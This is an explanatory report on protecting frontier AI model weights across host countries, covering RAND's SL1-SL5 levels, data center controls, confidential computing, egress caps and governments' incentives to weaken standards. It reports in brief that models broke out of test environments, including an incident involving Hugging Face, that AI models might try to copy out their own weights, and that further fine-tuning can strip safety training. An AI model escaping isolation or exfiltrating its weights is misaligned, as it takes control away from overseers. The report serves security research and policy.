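# Securing AI Model Weights Across Countries That Compete for AI Investment

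## What model weights are and why their location matters

A trained artificial intelligence model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model produces the outputs its developer wants. After that, the weights and a modest amount of supporting code are enough to run the model. Developers keep the weights of their most capable models, known as frontier models, in data centers. Many governments compete to attract data centers to their countries, and they ask for very different levels of protection for the files inside.

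### The file and what a thief could do with it

The size of a weight file is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. One trillion weights take up one terabyte at one byte each, or two terabytes at two bytes each. RAND, an American research organisation, assumed in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* that frontier models run to terabytes and would keep growing. A terabyte still fits on a pocket-sized drive, and sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. The size does help the defender somewhat, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than the theft of a design idea, which an engineer can memorise.

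The file is worth stealing because a model costs far more to train than to use. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). These models and prices are old, but a thief today still avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, though RAND thought an attacker might work this out from the weights.

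A developer that discovers a theft can fix the weakness that allowed it, but it can't get the copy back. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about weights that developers publish deliberately. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already saved the file keeps it. The developer also can't be sure of fixing a flaw it finds later, because it can't push an update to copies that other people hold.

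Theft also weakens a model's safeguards, some of which are not in the weights file. A company that runs its own model can monitor requests, filter answers and ban accounts, but it cannot do this for a stolen copy that a thief runs privately. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which could detect and ban users whose requests might have supported biological weapons development partly because Claude runs on a system that Anthropic oversees.

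*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that other safeguards are in the weights themselves. These remain in a stolen copy, but whoever holds it can remove them with further training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects experiments that show this. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues did something similar with roughly one hundred training examples. Qi and colleagues found that further training weakened a model's refusals even when the data was harmless.

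All of that work used models that are now several generations old, and defences have improved since. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can resist later tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. OpenAI tried to retrain its own open gpt-oss models for harmful purposes and reported that they stayed below its thresholds for high capability. However, Bengio and colleagues also cite research in which bad actors could still disable safeguards by retraining, and they consider it uncertain how well the newer defences would withstand real attacks. A developer that expects to keep its weights private presumably has less reason to give up useful abilities for tamper resistance, so safeguards might well be easier to strip from a stolen frontier model than from one designed for release.

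### Closed weights, open weights and the number of copies

Closed weights are kept by the developer, and users reach the model only through a service. Open weights are published for anyone to download. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports on a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that, once outsiders hold the weights, safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable". According to RAND, securing any particular copy has no value after the weights are published, so their location doesn't matter. The rest of the discussion therefore concerns closed weights.

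The value of keeping model weights closed depends partly on how far open models lag behind. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models led the best open ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. According to CBS News, the Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the top American models overall but beats some frontier closed models in certain categories. On these figures, containment (keeping every usable copy inside systems that the developer has authorised) gives the developer months of exclusive control, and its value depends on what a frontier model can do before an open model matches it. In the talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart, a co-leader of a task force on protecting AI from state attackers, gives a reason for containment that would hold even if closed models lost their lead. Rivals with similarly capable models have more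 reason to sabotage each other's, and a site that cannot keep thieves out will struggle to keep saboteurs out.

A developer holds many copies of the same weights. During training, the cluster saves the weights at intervals so that a crash does not destroy the work. Researchers need copies to study and fine-tune. The company's staff use the model, paying customers use it through a service, and sometimes a separate organisation runs it on its own premises. RAND treats each of these as a distinct setting that needs protection, and it lists extra, less secure copies as one way a thief can get around a well-defended system. Thiergart said in May 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' laptops, although she expected developers to move them back into data centers.

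Training and research copies of the weights can stay in a few places, but the copies that serve users spread to more sites. A model can answer a question only where its weights are loaded into chips' memory, and any answer may draw on any part of the weights, so each serving site needs the whole file. If one chip holds 150 gigabytes, a one-terabyte model needs at least seven chips, and a site with 7,000 chips could run a thousand copies.

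Developers add sites for ordinary commercial reasons. One site may not have enough power or chips to meet worldwide demand. Users get faster answers from a nearby data center. A second site keeps the service running when the first one fails, and some customers want their data to stay in their own country or region. Each added site holds a complete copy of the weights file, often in another country. RAND treats constant online availability as a basic constraint on how far a developer can isolate its weights.

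### Four countries with a hold on one copy

A country can have some control over a copy of the weights if the data center is located there, the company that owns or operates the data center is based there, the developer is based there, or the chips come from there.

In a hypothetical case, a French developer rents capacity in a Kenyan data center to serve customers in East Africa. A Singaporean company owns and runs the building. The chips are American and reached Kenya under an export licence, a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad.

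Kenya hosts the data center, so its police can reach the site and its courts can order access to it. Kenya can also attach security conditions to a building permit or grid connection. Singapore has authority over the company and could give orders to its directors, who manage the staff with administrator accounts in Kenya. France could regulate what its developer does with the weights anywhere, and could even forbid the copy in Kenya. The United States has no officers at the site, but it could attach conditions to chip exports and withhold the next shipment if the operator breaks them.

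These holds do not create a single security standard. France might require its developer to protect the weights strongly while Kenya requires very little. The developer would then have to secure the additional protection through a contract with its Singaporean landlord. The four governments may also have different priorities. Kenya might care most about the investment, and the United States about who uses the chips.

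The host country's hold is the most physical of the four. RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to steal weights includes hacking, bribery, extortion, planting a candidate in a job, armed break-in and military takeover. Control of territory matters a great deal for the last two. Most of RAND's analysis assumes a foreign state working in secret, but RAND also warns that organisations based in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets "will have a significantly harder time securing their weights". That warning concerns an organisation's home country, but the same reasoning extends to a site rented abroad, where the local authorities may not need to hack anything to get the weights.

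### The SL1 to SL5 scale

RAND's report also introduced the scale that much of the field now uses to rate how well a copy of the weights is protected. Each of its five security levels is defined by the kind of attacker that a system at that level should stop.

| Level | What the system should stop | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who attack at random |
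| SL2 | Most opportunistic efforts by professionals | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority or untargeted work |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
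| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The few operations that the most capable states put first |

RAND says a system at SL1 through SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers defined for its level, but only that one "could plausibly" claim this of a system at SL5. The difference between SL4 and SL5 is largely how high a priority the attacker gives the operation. The leading institutions can mount more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year, while SL5 covers the handful on which a state will spend almost anything. The levels address insiders only from SL3 up, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system that stops at SL2.

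A security level applies to a particular system, so one company can hold the same weights at SL3 in one country and SL2 in another. RAND described its lists of measures for each level as a rough guide, not a compliance standard. The 32 experts it interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

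Developers publish little about how well they protect their weights. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have begun on parts of SL4, and that some were much lower. This is one informed person's guess, and it is more than a year old. Bengio and colleagues found that some developers had committed to protect their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which is roughly SL3, and that others had made no public security commitment.

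Guidance on how to move up the scale has become more concrete since then. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks that level into 262 controls, which it expects an organisation could put in place within six to twelve months. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026), a first attempt to write down requirements for that level, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public.

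### The public record of theft

Bengio and colleagues state that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights. RAND, however, counted at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral, a French developer, in 2024. Meta had already sent its weights to approved researchers when the file appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both leaks began with a copy that the developer had given to someone else, so neither required breaking into the developer's own systems.

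The lack of known thefts of model weights is weak evidence that they are secure, because a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay inside a network for years before being found, and many of the national security experts it spoke to said that the great majority of the state attacks they knew of had never become public. It is also possible that attackers have not stolen weights so far because they have found easier ways to get what they want.

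In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* describes the exposure of internal datasets and user credentials. In October, criminals twice stole data from Fireworks, which supplies AI infrastructure to more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) lists billing records, access credentials, datasets and "other AI-related data", which could include weights. In the second Fireworks breach, the attackers got in through an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines, so the weak point was in facilities Fireworks did not run. None of these breaches is a confirmed theft of weights.

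News reports often describe other losses as stolen AI, including the theft of trade secrets, and these call for different remedies. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that a weight file works at once, whereas a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. That person, however, can keep applying it to every later model. Such know-how is also harder to protect because it is spread across code, documents and conversation. The two losses overlap a little, since weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

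Another is the unauthorised use of a model that keeps running on its owner's machines. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a decoy server that the security company Symantec disguised as an unprotected AI service. It logged more than 127,000 outside requests, including instructions for an automated agent that would plan break-ins at the victim's expense. The attackers take access to the model, which the owner can end by closing the connection or cancelling the key, though Symantec's researchers call this a "stolen model".

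Finally, a rival can imitate a model without touching its weights by collecting its answers and training another model on them, which is called distillation. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in an OpenAI service that let researchers at the security firm Xint move a model's reasoning traces, the intermediate steps it writes before answering, from one model to another. This could make distillation cheaper, though the researchers did not catch anyone using the flaw that way. RAND includes distillation in its catalogue of attacks on weights because a good enough imitation serves some of the same purposes as the original. But an imitator can work from anywhere through the public service, so stronger security at a data center in Kenya or France would not slow them down.

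## How weights are kept inside a data center

Developers protect closed weights with many overlapping measures because each one leaves gaps. Encryption protects weights stored on a disk, but usually not while a chip is using them. Guarded doors keep strangers out, but they don't stop an employee with a pass from stealing the weights.

Most current thinking about these measures goes back to RAND's 2024 report, which gave each of the five security levels a list of minimum measures. The lists are cumulative, so a system at SL3 should also have everything from SL1 and SL2. These are some of the main steps:

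| Level | Storage | People | Use and output | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Encryption on a best-effort basis | Access for relevant groups only, with a log | No special limits | Not specified |
| SL2 | Servers only, with keys in a management system | Hardware security keys for anyone with access | A record of every sensitive interaction | Not specified |
| SL3 | Central storage on dedicated devices | Approval by more than one person; an insider threat programme | A narrow software interface | 2 |
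| SL4 | Isolated storage | Occasional integrity tests of employees | Confidential computing; a hardware limit on output | 4 |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network | Supervision for everyone on site | Strict limits on any outside connection | 8 |

The last column counts separate layers of security, each of which should hold if the others fail. RAND warned that strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another.

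### Fewer copies, with encryption for each

Under RAND's SL2 list, the developer should keep all training and research copies of the weights on servers, not laptops. Researchers may copy the weights to another server that meets the same requirements, but the developer should either block other copies or search for them regularly. At SL3, the developer manages storage centrally and dedicates machines to it.

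Keeping fewer copies of the weights gives the security team fewer machines to patch, guard and monitor. RAND calls centralisation a prerequisite for many other kinds of control, since a team can't protect a copy it doesn't know about. But a developer can only remove copies it doesn't need, and serving customers from ten sites takes at least ten copies, however few it keeps for research.

Encryption scrambles each copy so that only someone with the key can read it. RAND asks for keys of at least 128 bits at SL1 and 256 bits at SL2. Nobody can guess a key of either length, so the more useful change at SL2 is probably storing the keys in a protected management system. Someone who steals an encrypted drive then can't read the weights on it. Encryption does not protect the weights from someone who has the key, or on a machine that has already decrypted them. At SL5, RAND also recommends having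 no backup method of recovering a key. This removes one way for an attacker to get the key, but a developer that loses the key could lose access to its own model.

Weights also need protection when they move between sites. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires every link between facilities to have two encryption devices in a row, made by different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. The SL5 Task Force, the group behind the standard, is unsure whether even this would secure a long-distance link against the most capable states. That uncertainty matters for a developer with sites in several countries.

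### A narrow interface to the model

Most people who work with a model can run it or train it further on new data without reading its weights. At SL3, RAND therefore recommends that authorised users reach the weights only through software that offers a few simple operations. A researcher, for example, submits a training job and gets back the results. This software should contain as little code as possible, because the security team has to check all of it.

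The SL5 standard applies the same idea to the layout of the data center. The weights stay in a "Weight Enclave", a separate network inside a single building that holds only the model and the systems that need access to it. All code must be tested and cryptographically signed before it can run there. Staff can't open interactive coding sessions in the enclave, although much research is done that way. They can open them in a wider SL5 network around the enclave, where experiments written by AI models also run. Neither network connects to the internet.

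A narrow interface protects well against mistakes, which matters because RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to employees who mean no harm. It protects less well against anyone with the authority to change the interface. It also depends on effective isolation. In 2026, models at more than one developer reached systems outside test environments that were supposed to be isolated.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND argued that better interfaces ease the problem, because a developer can then let many people use the model while very few have access to the weights file. This seems right for routine work, but somebody still has to maintain the interface and hold the keys.

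### Two-person approval and staff vetting

The SL5 standard requires two authorised people for sensitive operations on the weights or their keys, one of them from a small group of custodians with the highest clearance. The developer can enforce this mathematically by splitting a key so that neither person's share works alone. This prevents one bribed or careless employee from moving the weights, though two who cooperate still can. The underlying American guidance suggests rotating the pairs to make such cooperation harder, and warns that waiting for a second person can be dangerous in an emergency.

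Vetting is meant to keep unreliable people out of those roles. The task force proposes five tiers, from ordinary corporate staff to the custodians. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and for the top two tiers the company also interviews the candidate and references. The company repeats the check every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest. People in the middle tier report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and custodians also accept restrictions after they leave.

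The task force calls private vetting "inherently limited", because a company may use only sources it can lawfully access. It thinks developers may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, said in 2025 that ordinary US security clearances were too slow for the industry. Thiergart also said that an extremely high proportion of technical staff at American developers were not US citizens, and that some of them might be irreplaceable.

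These limits get worse across borders. The task force has not settled how to screen staff in international offices to an equivalent standard, and it doubts whether intensive staff monitoring is feasible even in California and Illinois, given their privacy laws. An operator abroad hires under local law and relies on local records. Technicians with the same job in different countries could therefore get very different checks, even if the developer wrote the same requirement into both contracts.

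### The building and the hardware

At SL2, a data center run by any standard cloud provider meets RAND's requirements for buildings. At SL3, guards also search the premises for intruders and unauthorized devices. At SL4, nobody may bring a device near the systems that store the weights.

The SL5 standard goes much further, borrowing from the rules that American intelligence agencies follow for rooms where they handle secret material. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, with windows only where safety codes require them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times, and everyone else, including a supplier's repair technician, needs an escort. If an alarm goes off, responders must arrive within five minutes if protected material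 is in the open, or fifteen if it is in approved locked containers.

Electronic equipment also gives off faint signals that can reveal what it is doing. The standard therefore calls for shielded rooms, and for shielded racks around the machines that process the weights. The racks must weaken the signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a comparison of existing standards, found that they rarely recommend sufficient controls of this kind outside classified environments. A data center could therefore meet ordinary industry standards and still fall well short of this shielding requirement.

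Physical protection works best when the local authorities are on the defender's side. A five-minute response depends on a force that will come and can be trusted, and at a rented site abroad that force may be the host country's police. Walls and guards that would delay a burglar do very little to delay the host government, so protection against the host has to come mostly from the hardware.

The hardware needs checking too. At SL3, RAND extends supply chain checks to everything in the building, including the air conditioners. Under the SL5 standard, developers keep an inventory of suppliers, pass security requirements down to subcontractors and inspect critical components, for instance with X-rays and electrical tests. They also test a sample from each delivery of AI chips before accepting it, to confirm that the security features work.

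Such checks can catch counterfeits and crude tampering. They provide less assurance about the chip itself, because a buyer tests only some chips and a change made during manufacturing could bypass every other protection. Buying from several suppliers reduces reliance on any one of them, but the task force asks for this only "where feasible", and few companies make the most advanced AI chips. The United States has a programme for trusted chip manufacturing, but private companies can use it only when they work for the government.

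### Confidential computing

Weights also need protection while they are in use, because a chip has to work on decrypted weights to answer a question. On an ordinary server, whoever administers the machine could in principle read them from memory. Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data encrypted and isolated from the machine's operator while the chip processes it.

The SL5 standard describes how chips should protect weights inside a data center. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, giving it an identity that nobody can forge. When the chip starts, it measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with that key. The developer, who may be in another country, checks the signature to confirm that a genuine chip is running approved software. The developer sends the weights only after this check, called attestation, succeeds. The chip blocks the host computer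 from accessing its memory, decrypts the weights internally, does the computation, and encrypts any data that must go back through the host. Chips that share a large model also encrypt the traffic between them.

The French developer with a copy in a Kenyan data center could keep the decryption key in France and release it only to chips that pass the check. The Singaporean company's administrators would then run machines whose contents they couldn't read. The technology matters so much for weights abroad because it replaces some of the trust in the operator and the host country with trust in the chip.

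RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities*, which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts, ranked confidential computing as the fourth most important of all the field's priorities.

Commercial chips still had gaps in March 2026. According to the task force, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the host's processor for memory isolation and for checking code, so the chip doesn't control its own protection in the way the standard requires. Manufacturers also don't claim that their chips resist physical attack. This second gap matters in the Kenyan example because the operator and the local authorities have physical access to the machines. A well-equipped laboratory could extract secrets from a chip even if the operator's software could not.

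The task force also worries that a series of individually approved operations could together leak data. One remedy is for the chip to accept only approved sequences, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. Another is to bundle operations into larger units and verify that no combination of them leaks data. The second approach doesn't need the manufacturer's help, but it complicates the developer's software. The task force lists as an open question whether either approach would work for training, serving and research.

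### Secure weight modules

A secure weight module would take the same idea further. Banks and certificate authorities already use hardware security modules, sealed devices that hold a cryptographic key and use it on request but never release it. RAND recommended developing something similar for AI models. The device would answer questions but have no function for releasing the weights. *AI Security Priorities* ranked a tamper-proof module of this kind eighth in importance.

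The main difficulty is the size of the weights. A cryptographic key is only a few dozen bytes, so an ordinary hardware security module can store it on one small chip. A frontier model takes up terabytes, and the system uses its weights to produce every word. A module for weights would have to enclose fast memory and powerful processors, perhaps a whole rack of them, and would still need power, cooling and repairs. Tamper protection could include wiping the data when someone opens the case. That would be tolerable for a serving copy, which the developer can replace, but much less so for the only recent copy from a training run.

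If it worked, a secure weight module would help most at sites with weak local protection, because the protection would come with the hardware. A host government could seize the device or switch it off, but it would not get the weights. The developer would have to trust the manufacturer completely, and the module would not stop people from learning from the model's answers. It is still a proposal, so governments can't yet use it as a reason to relax other requirements.

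### Capping what can leave

An egress limit slows theft of the weights if the measures above fail to stop someone from reaching them. It caps the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so even someone with full access to those systems would need a long time to send the file out. RAND includes a hardware-enforced output limit at SL4 and above, and the SL5 standard makes it the last line of defence around each enclave. The limit has to be physical because an intruder who controls the software could switch off a software limit.

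One terabyte is eight trillion bits. Transferring it takes about 2.2 hours if the cap is one gigabit per second, and about 93 days if the cap is one megabit per second. Developers can compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, with some loss of quality. A copy compressed to a quarter of the size takes a quarter of the time to transfer.

| Cap on outgoing data | Full copy (1 TB) | Compressed copy (250 GB) |
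|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 7.6 months |

The developer therefore has to set the limit based on the smallest copy that would still be worth stealing. A cap of about 63 kilobits per second would make a 250-gigabyte copy take a year. A year is a reasonable target if closed models lead open ones by less than that, as Bengio and colleagues estimated, because the stolen model would be out of date by the time the copy finished.

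These times assume that the thief uses the whole allowance. Real users take up some of it, which slows the thief down but also means that a tight limit can restrict legitimate use. At roughly four bytes per token, one megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens of text, which is plenty for a research team. But if a public site runs a thousand copies of a model, and each writes 1,000 tokens a second across all its users, the answers alone need about 32 megabits per second. A thief who used all of a cap that size could take the full terabyte in under three days, or the compressed copy in about 17 hours.

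This may explain some of the disagreement among RAND's experts. Some called output limits incredibly useful and said legitimate users would hardly notice them. Others said the limits were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. The first group is probably right about a research site, and the second may well be right about a busy commercial one.

A developer can make room under the cap by sending out less data. The SL5 standard suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they cross the boundary. If nine-tenths of the tokens in the example were reasoning, the site would need only 3.2 megabits per second, and at that rate the full file would take about 29 days to leave. The developer can also move systems that need large amounts of data into the enclave, or send out summaries instead of full results.

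A developer with copies in many countries has to consider the total rate at which data can leave its sites, as well as the cap at each one. Ten sites capped at one megabit per second can together let out ten megabits per second. If one site has no cap, the caps at the other sites are nearly pointless, because a thief needs only one copy.

A cap on outgoing data works even when nobody notices the theft. This matters because FAI found that monitoring methods from ordinary business networks may be infeasible at the data volumes of an AI data center, and that the cost of idle chips complicates any decision to shut systems down. But a cap covers only the network, so guards and two-person rules are still needed to stop someone from carrying out a drive. The SL5 standard leaves the size of the cap to each developer, and the task force says a developer will need other controls if its model is not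 much larger than the output it has to produce.

### What SL5 would require, and by when

The first version of the SL5 standard, dated March 2026, has 43 controls in 10 families. The task force wrote it as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An overlay lists only what it adds or changes, so a company that already follows the catalogue can see what is new. The standard is designed to counter operations comparable to a thousand people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and access to a state's infrastructure.

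This version focuses on work that developers must begin years ahead. Shielding has to be installed during construction. Security features have to be designed into a chip before it is manufactured, so a customer that asks for them later has to wait for another generation. Vetting enough people to staff every shift also takes time. The controls depend on one another, so a developer with a perfect building could still fail if no suitable chips are on the market. The task force lists whether such chips will be available in time as an open question.

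The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The date reflects its main use case, a company close to automating its own AI research. The task force cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, so the target leaves no spare time and could be too late.

The standard doesn't estimate what these measures would cost. RAND says only that cost and effort rise significantly with each level. *AI Security Priorities* calls for public funding for measures that individual companies "cannot justify commercially", which suggests that its contributors don't expect companies to reach SL5 without it. Several of its authors work for a company that sells security services to developers and could gain from such spending. The claim is still plausible, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on people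 other than the developer.

These security rules would slow research. Weight Enclaves at different sites are not allowed to connect directly over a network, and any transfer above the egress limit has to travel on encrypted drives. A training run split across two sites normally exchanges updates constantly, and each update can be as large as the model. Sending a one-terabyte update at one megabit per second would take about three months. The task force suggests that daily deliveries of drives might work for some kinds of training, but it concedes that training across distant sites may be infeasible. Developers would have to choose between spreading a single run over several countries and meeting SL5.

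Thiergart added in her talk that the strict separation of information common in government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs", and that few leading engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data center. The standard therefore allows remote offices on the SL5 network, though each must meet the same building rules. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration.

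The standard has a larger gap for international hosting. Its network covers development, training and a company's internal use of its models, but includes no systems that the public can reach. In 2024, RAND similarly exempted production use from its requirement of complete isolation, and called for more research on serving customers at SL5. Thiergart asked whether a developer could serve customers at all at that level. The most demanding standard available therefore mostly protects copies that a developer could keep at home, and nobody has yet worked out how to apply SL5 to the copies that serve customers abroad, which many host countries are competing to attract.

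### What developers have promised

Developers mostly make their public promises about weight security in broader safety policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a draft Preparedness Framework that December. Under policies of this type, more dangerous models should be protected against more capable attackers. RAND observed in 2024 that these policies did not yet include concrete plans for the security measures, and it offered its security levels partly to fill that gap.

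Some developers have committed to roughly SL3, but how much protection this provides depends on their judgement of what the level requires. RAND warned that without a shared reference, organisations can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what robust security takes. Two developers could both promise to keep out criminal gangs, and one might do far less than the other to stop them.

Involvement in the SL5 standard gives a rough idea of which developers are preparing for stronger security. The published acknowledgments list the head of security at OpenAI, the deputy head at Anthropic and a former head at Google DeepMind, but nobody from Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer. The list was unfinished, and the people on it did not necessarily endorse the document, so it is evidence of interest more than commitment.

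Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so they can't promise to keep them inside a data center. The newsletter *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes most of the known frontier models from China as completely open and unprotected. The newsletter is a weak source, but its description fits with Moonshot's release of Kimi K3. Any Chinese model with closed weights would raise the same questions as a closed American one.

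Outsiders have little evidence of how much security developers actually achieve, beyond guesses like Thiergart's. No developer could have met the SL5 standard in March 2026, because the chips on the market did not meet its requirements. A developer that claims SL5 later might have no outside confirmation, because the standard lets a company's chief security officer certify its buildings. The task force itself asks whether such self-certification offers meaningful assurance.

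### What weight security leaves exposed

A developer could do everything described so far and still lose much of its advantage if a rival obtained its algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how to protect these insights. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a rival that obtained two years of these insights could do the same work with about an eighth of the computing.

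An egress limit doesn't stop insights from leaking, because ten kilobytes, enough for several pages of notes or code, passes through a one-megabit connection in less than a tenth of a second. An employee can also explain an idea in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues counted 44 ways for insights to get out, in nine categories. The experts they consulted thought that approaches exploiting people and defenders' weak habits were highly feasible even for the least capable attackers.

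The main defence is compartmentalisation, meaning each person knows only the part they need. The study sets out five levels for insights to match the five for weights. The lower levels mostly extend good business practice. The upper two could involve isolated facilities and limits on travel, remote work and communication, and some of these measures might need government help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting insights to interfere with productivity more than protecting weights does, because a company can secure a file of weights without changing how most of its staff talk to each other.

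Because weights reveal some of the methods behind them, a developer that wants to protect its insights has to secure the weights too and take further measures. It can reasonably secure the weights more strongly than the insights if it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights. For host countries, the difference is mostly location. Insights are found mainly where the researchers work, so a foreign data center that only serves customers puts fewer of them at risk, provided that the weights stay inside.

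Weights that are kept secret can still be sabotaged. RAND's 2024 levels do not cover sabotage or misuse of a model through its normal service. The SL5 standard does cover sabotage, and it requires developers to hold all outside data in a separate area until they have screened it for material that could corrupt a model. The task force acknowledges that the best screening available is "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". The task force also considers AI models possible insiders that might try to copy their own weights out. Many of the same barriers would apply to them, but the first version of the standard has no measures designed for that case.

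## Why a government might lower its standard, and what holds it back

Strong protection takes money and time, and the country hosting a data center gets only part of the benefit. If a thief copies weights from a site in Kenya, most of the harm may fall on people elsewhere, while the jobs and tax revenue stay in Kenya. A host government could therefore be tempted to require less security than its neighbours do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for governing the most capable models, lists this problem among its open questions, because strict rules could backfire if companies move to countries with looser ones.

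Governments competing for AI investment could enter a race to the bottom, each lowering its security standard to avoid losing investment to the others. How likely this is depends on how much investors care about security rules and on who else can impose them.

### Ways to lower a standard

A government can lower its standard without repealing any law. The examples in this table are invented.

| Form | What it might look like at a site that holds weights | Can outsiders see it? |
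|---|---|---|
| No rule | The country regulates buildings and personal data, but not model weights | Yes |
| Exemption | The security law leaves out data centers in a special economic zone | Usually |
| Delay | Operators get three more years to comply | Yes |
| Weak enforcement | The regulator has two inspectors and never visits | Rarely |
| Accepting the operator's own word | The operator certifies its own security and nobody checks | They can see the rule, but not the real level of protection |
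| Looser limits on owners and staff | An investment agreement waives checks on foreign shareholders or on technicians | Only if the agreement is public |

Other governments can read an exemption in a statute and object to it, but they can't easily tell whether inspectors visit. A government that wants the investment without a diplomatic dispute would probably prefer weak enforcement or a confidential waiver.

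Enforcement can differ even where the law is the same. Under the EU's AI Act, member states run regulatory sandboxes, supervised programmes in which companies test AI systems before selling them. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that developers may pick the sandboxes they see as least stringent.

Delaying the standard is a bigger concession for weights than for most things governments regulate, because open models would probably catch up with any closed model now at the site before a three-year grace period ended.

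A weak standard doesn't prove that a government lowered it to win investment. The government may never have considered model weights, or it may have nobody trained to inspect a data center. Better evidence would be a change in the rules shortly before a deal, or a minister's statement that investment was the reason.

### Why one weak site matters

Suppose a developer keeps copies of the same weights at several sites, and site *i* has a chance pᵢ of losing its copy in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that every site holds is the product of the individual chances of holding. The chance of at least one theft is therefore:

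1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

With five sites at 1% each, the total risk is 4.9% a year. Adding a sixth site at 10% nearly triples it, to 14.4%. Bringing that site up to the standard of the others would cut the total to 5.9%. Making the other five perfectly secure would surely be enormously expensive, and would only cut it to 10%.

Real sites are not independent, since a developer probably runs similar software at all of them and one flaw could expose every copy. This changes the conclusion very little, because the total risk is still between 10%, the risk at the weakest site, and 15%, the sum of the risks at all six. The weakest site matters even more if a thief can choose which site to target.

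### A host government's choice

An invented example shows why a government might accept that weak site. A data center project is worth $20 billion to the host country over its lifetime. Choosing a lax standard over a strict one raises the country's chance of winning the project from 50% to 60%, which is worth $2 billion in expected value.

The lax standard also raises the chance of theft at the host's site from 1% to 10% over the life of the project. If the host doesn't win, the project goes to a strict site in another country, where the chance is 1%. The lax standard therefore adds nine percentage points of risk in the 60% of cases where the host wins, or 5.4 points overall. If a theft costs the world $100 billion, the expected loss rises by $5.4 billion. The host bears 5% of that, or $0.27 billion.

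The host gains a net $1.73 billion. Everyone else bears $5.13 billion in expected harm, and the rival country loses the $2 billion in expected investment that the host gains.

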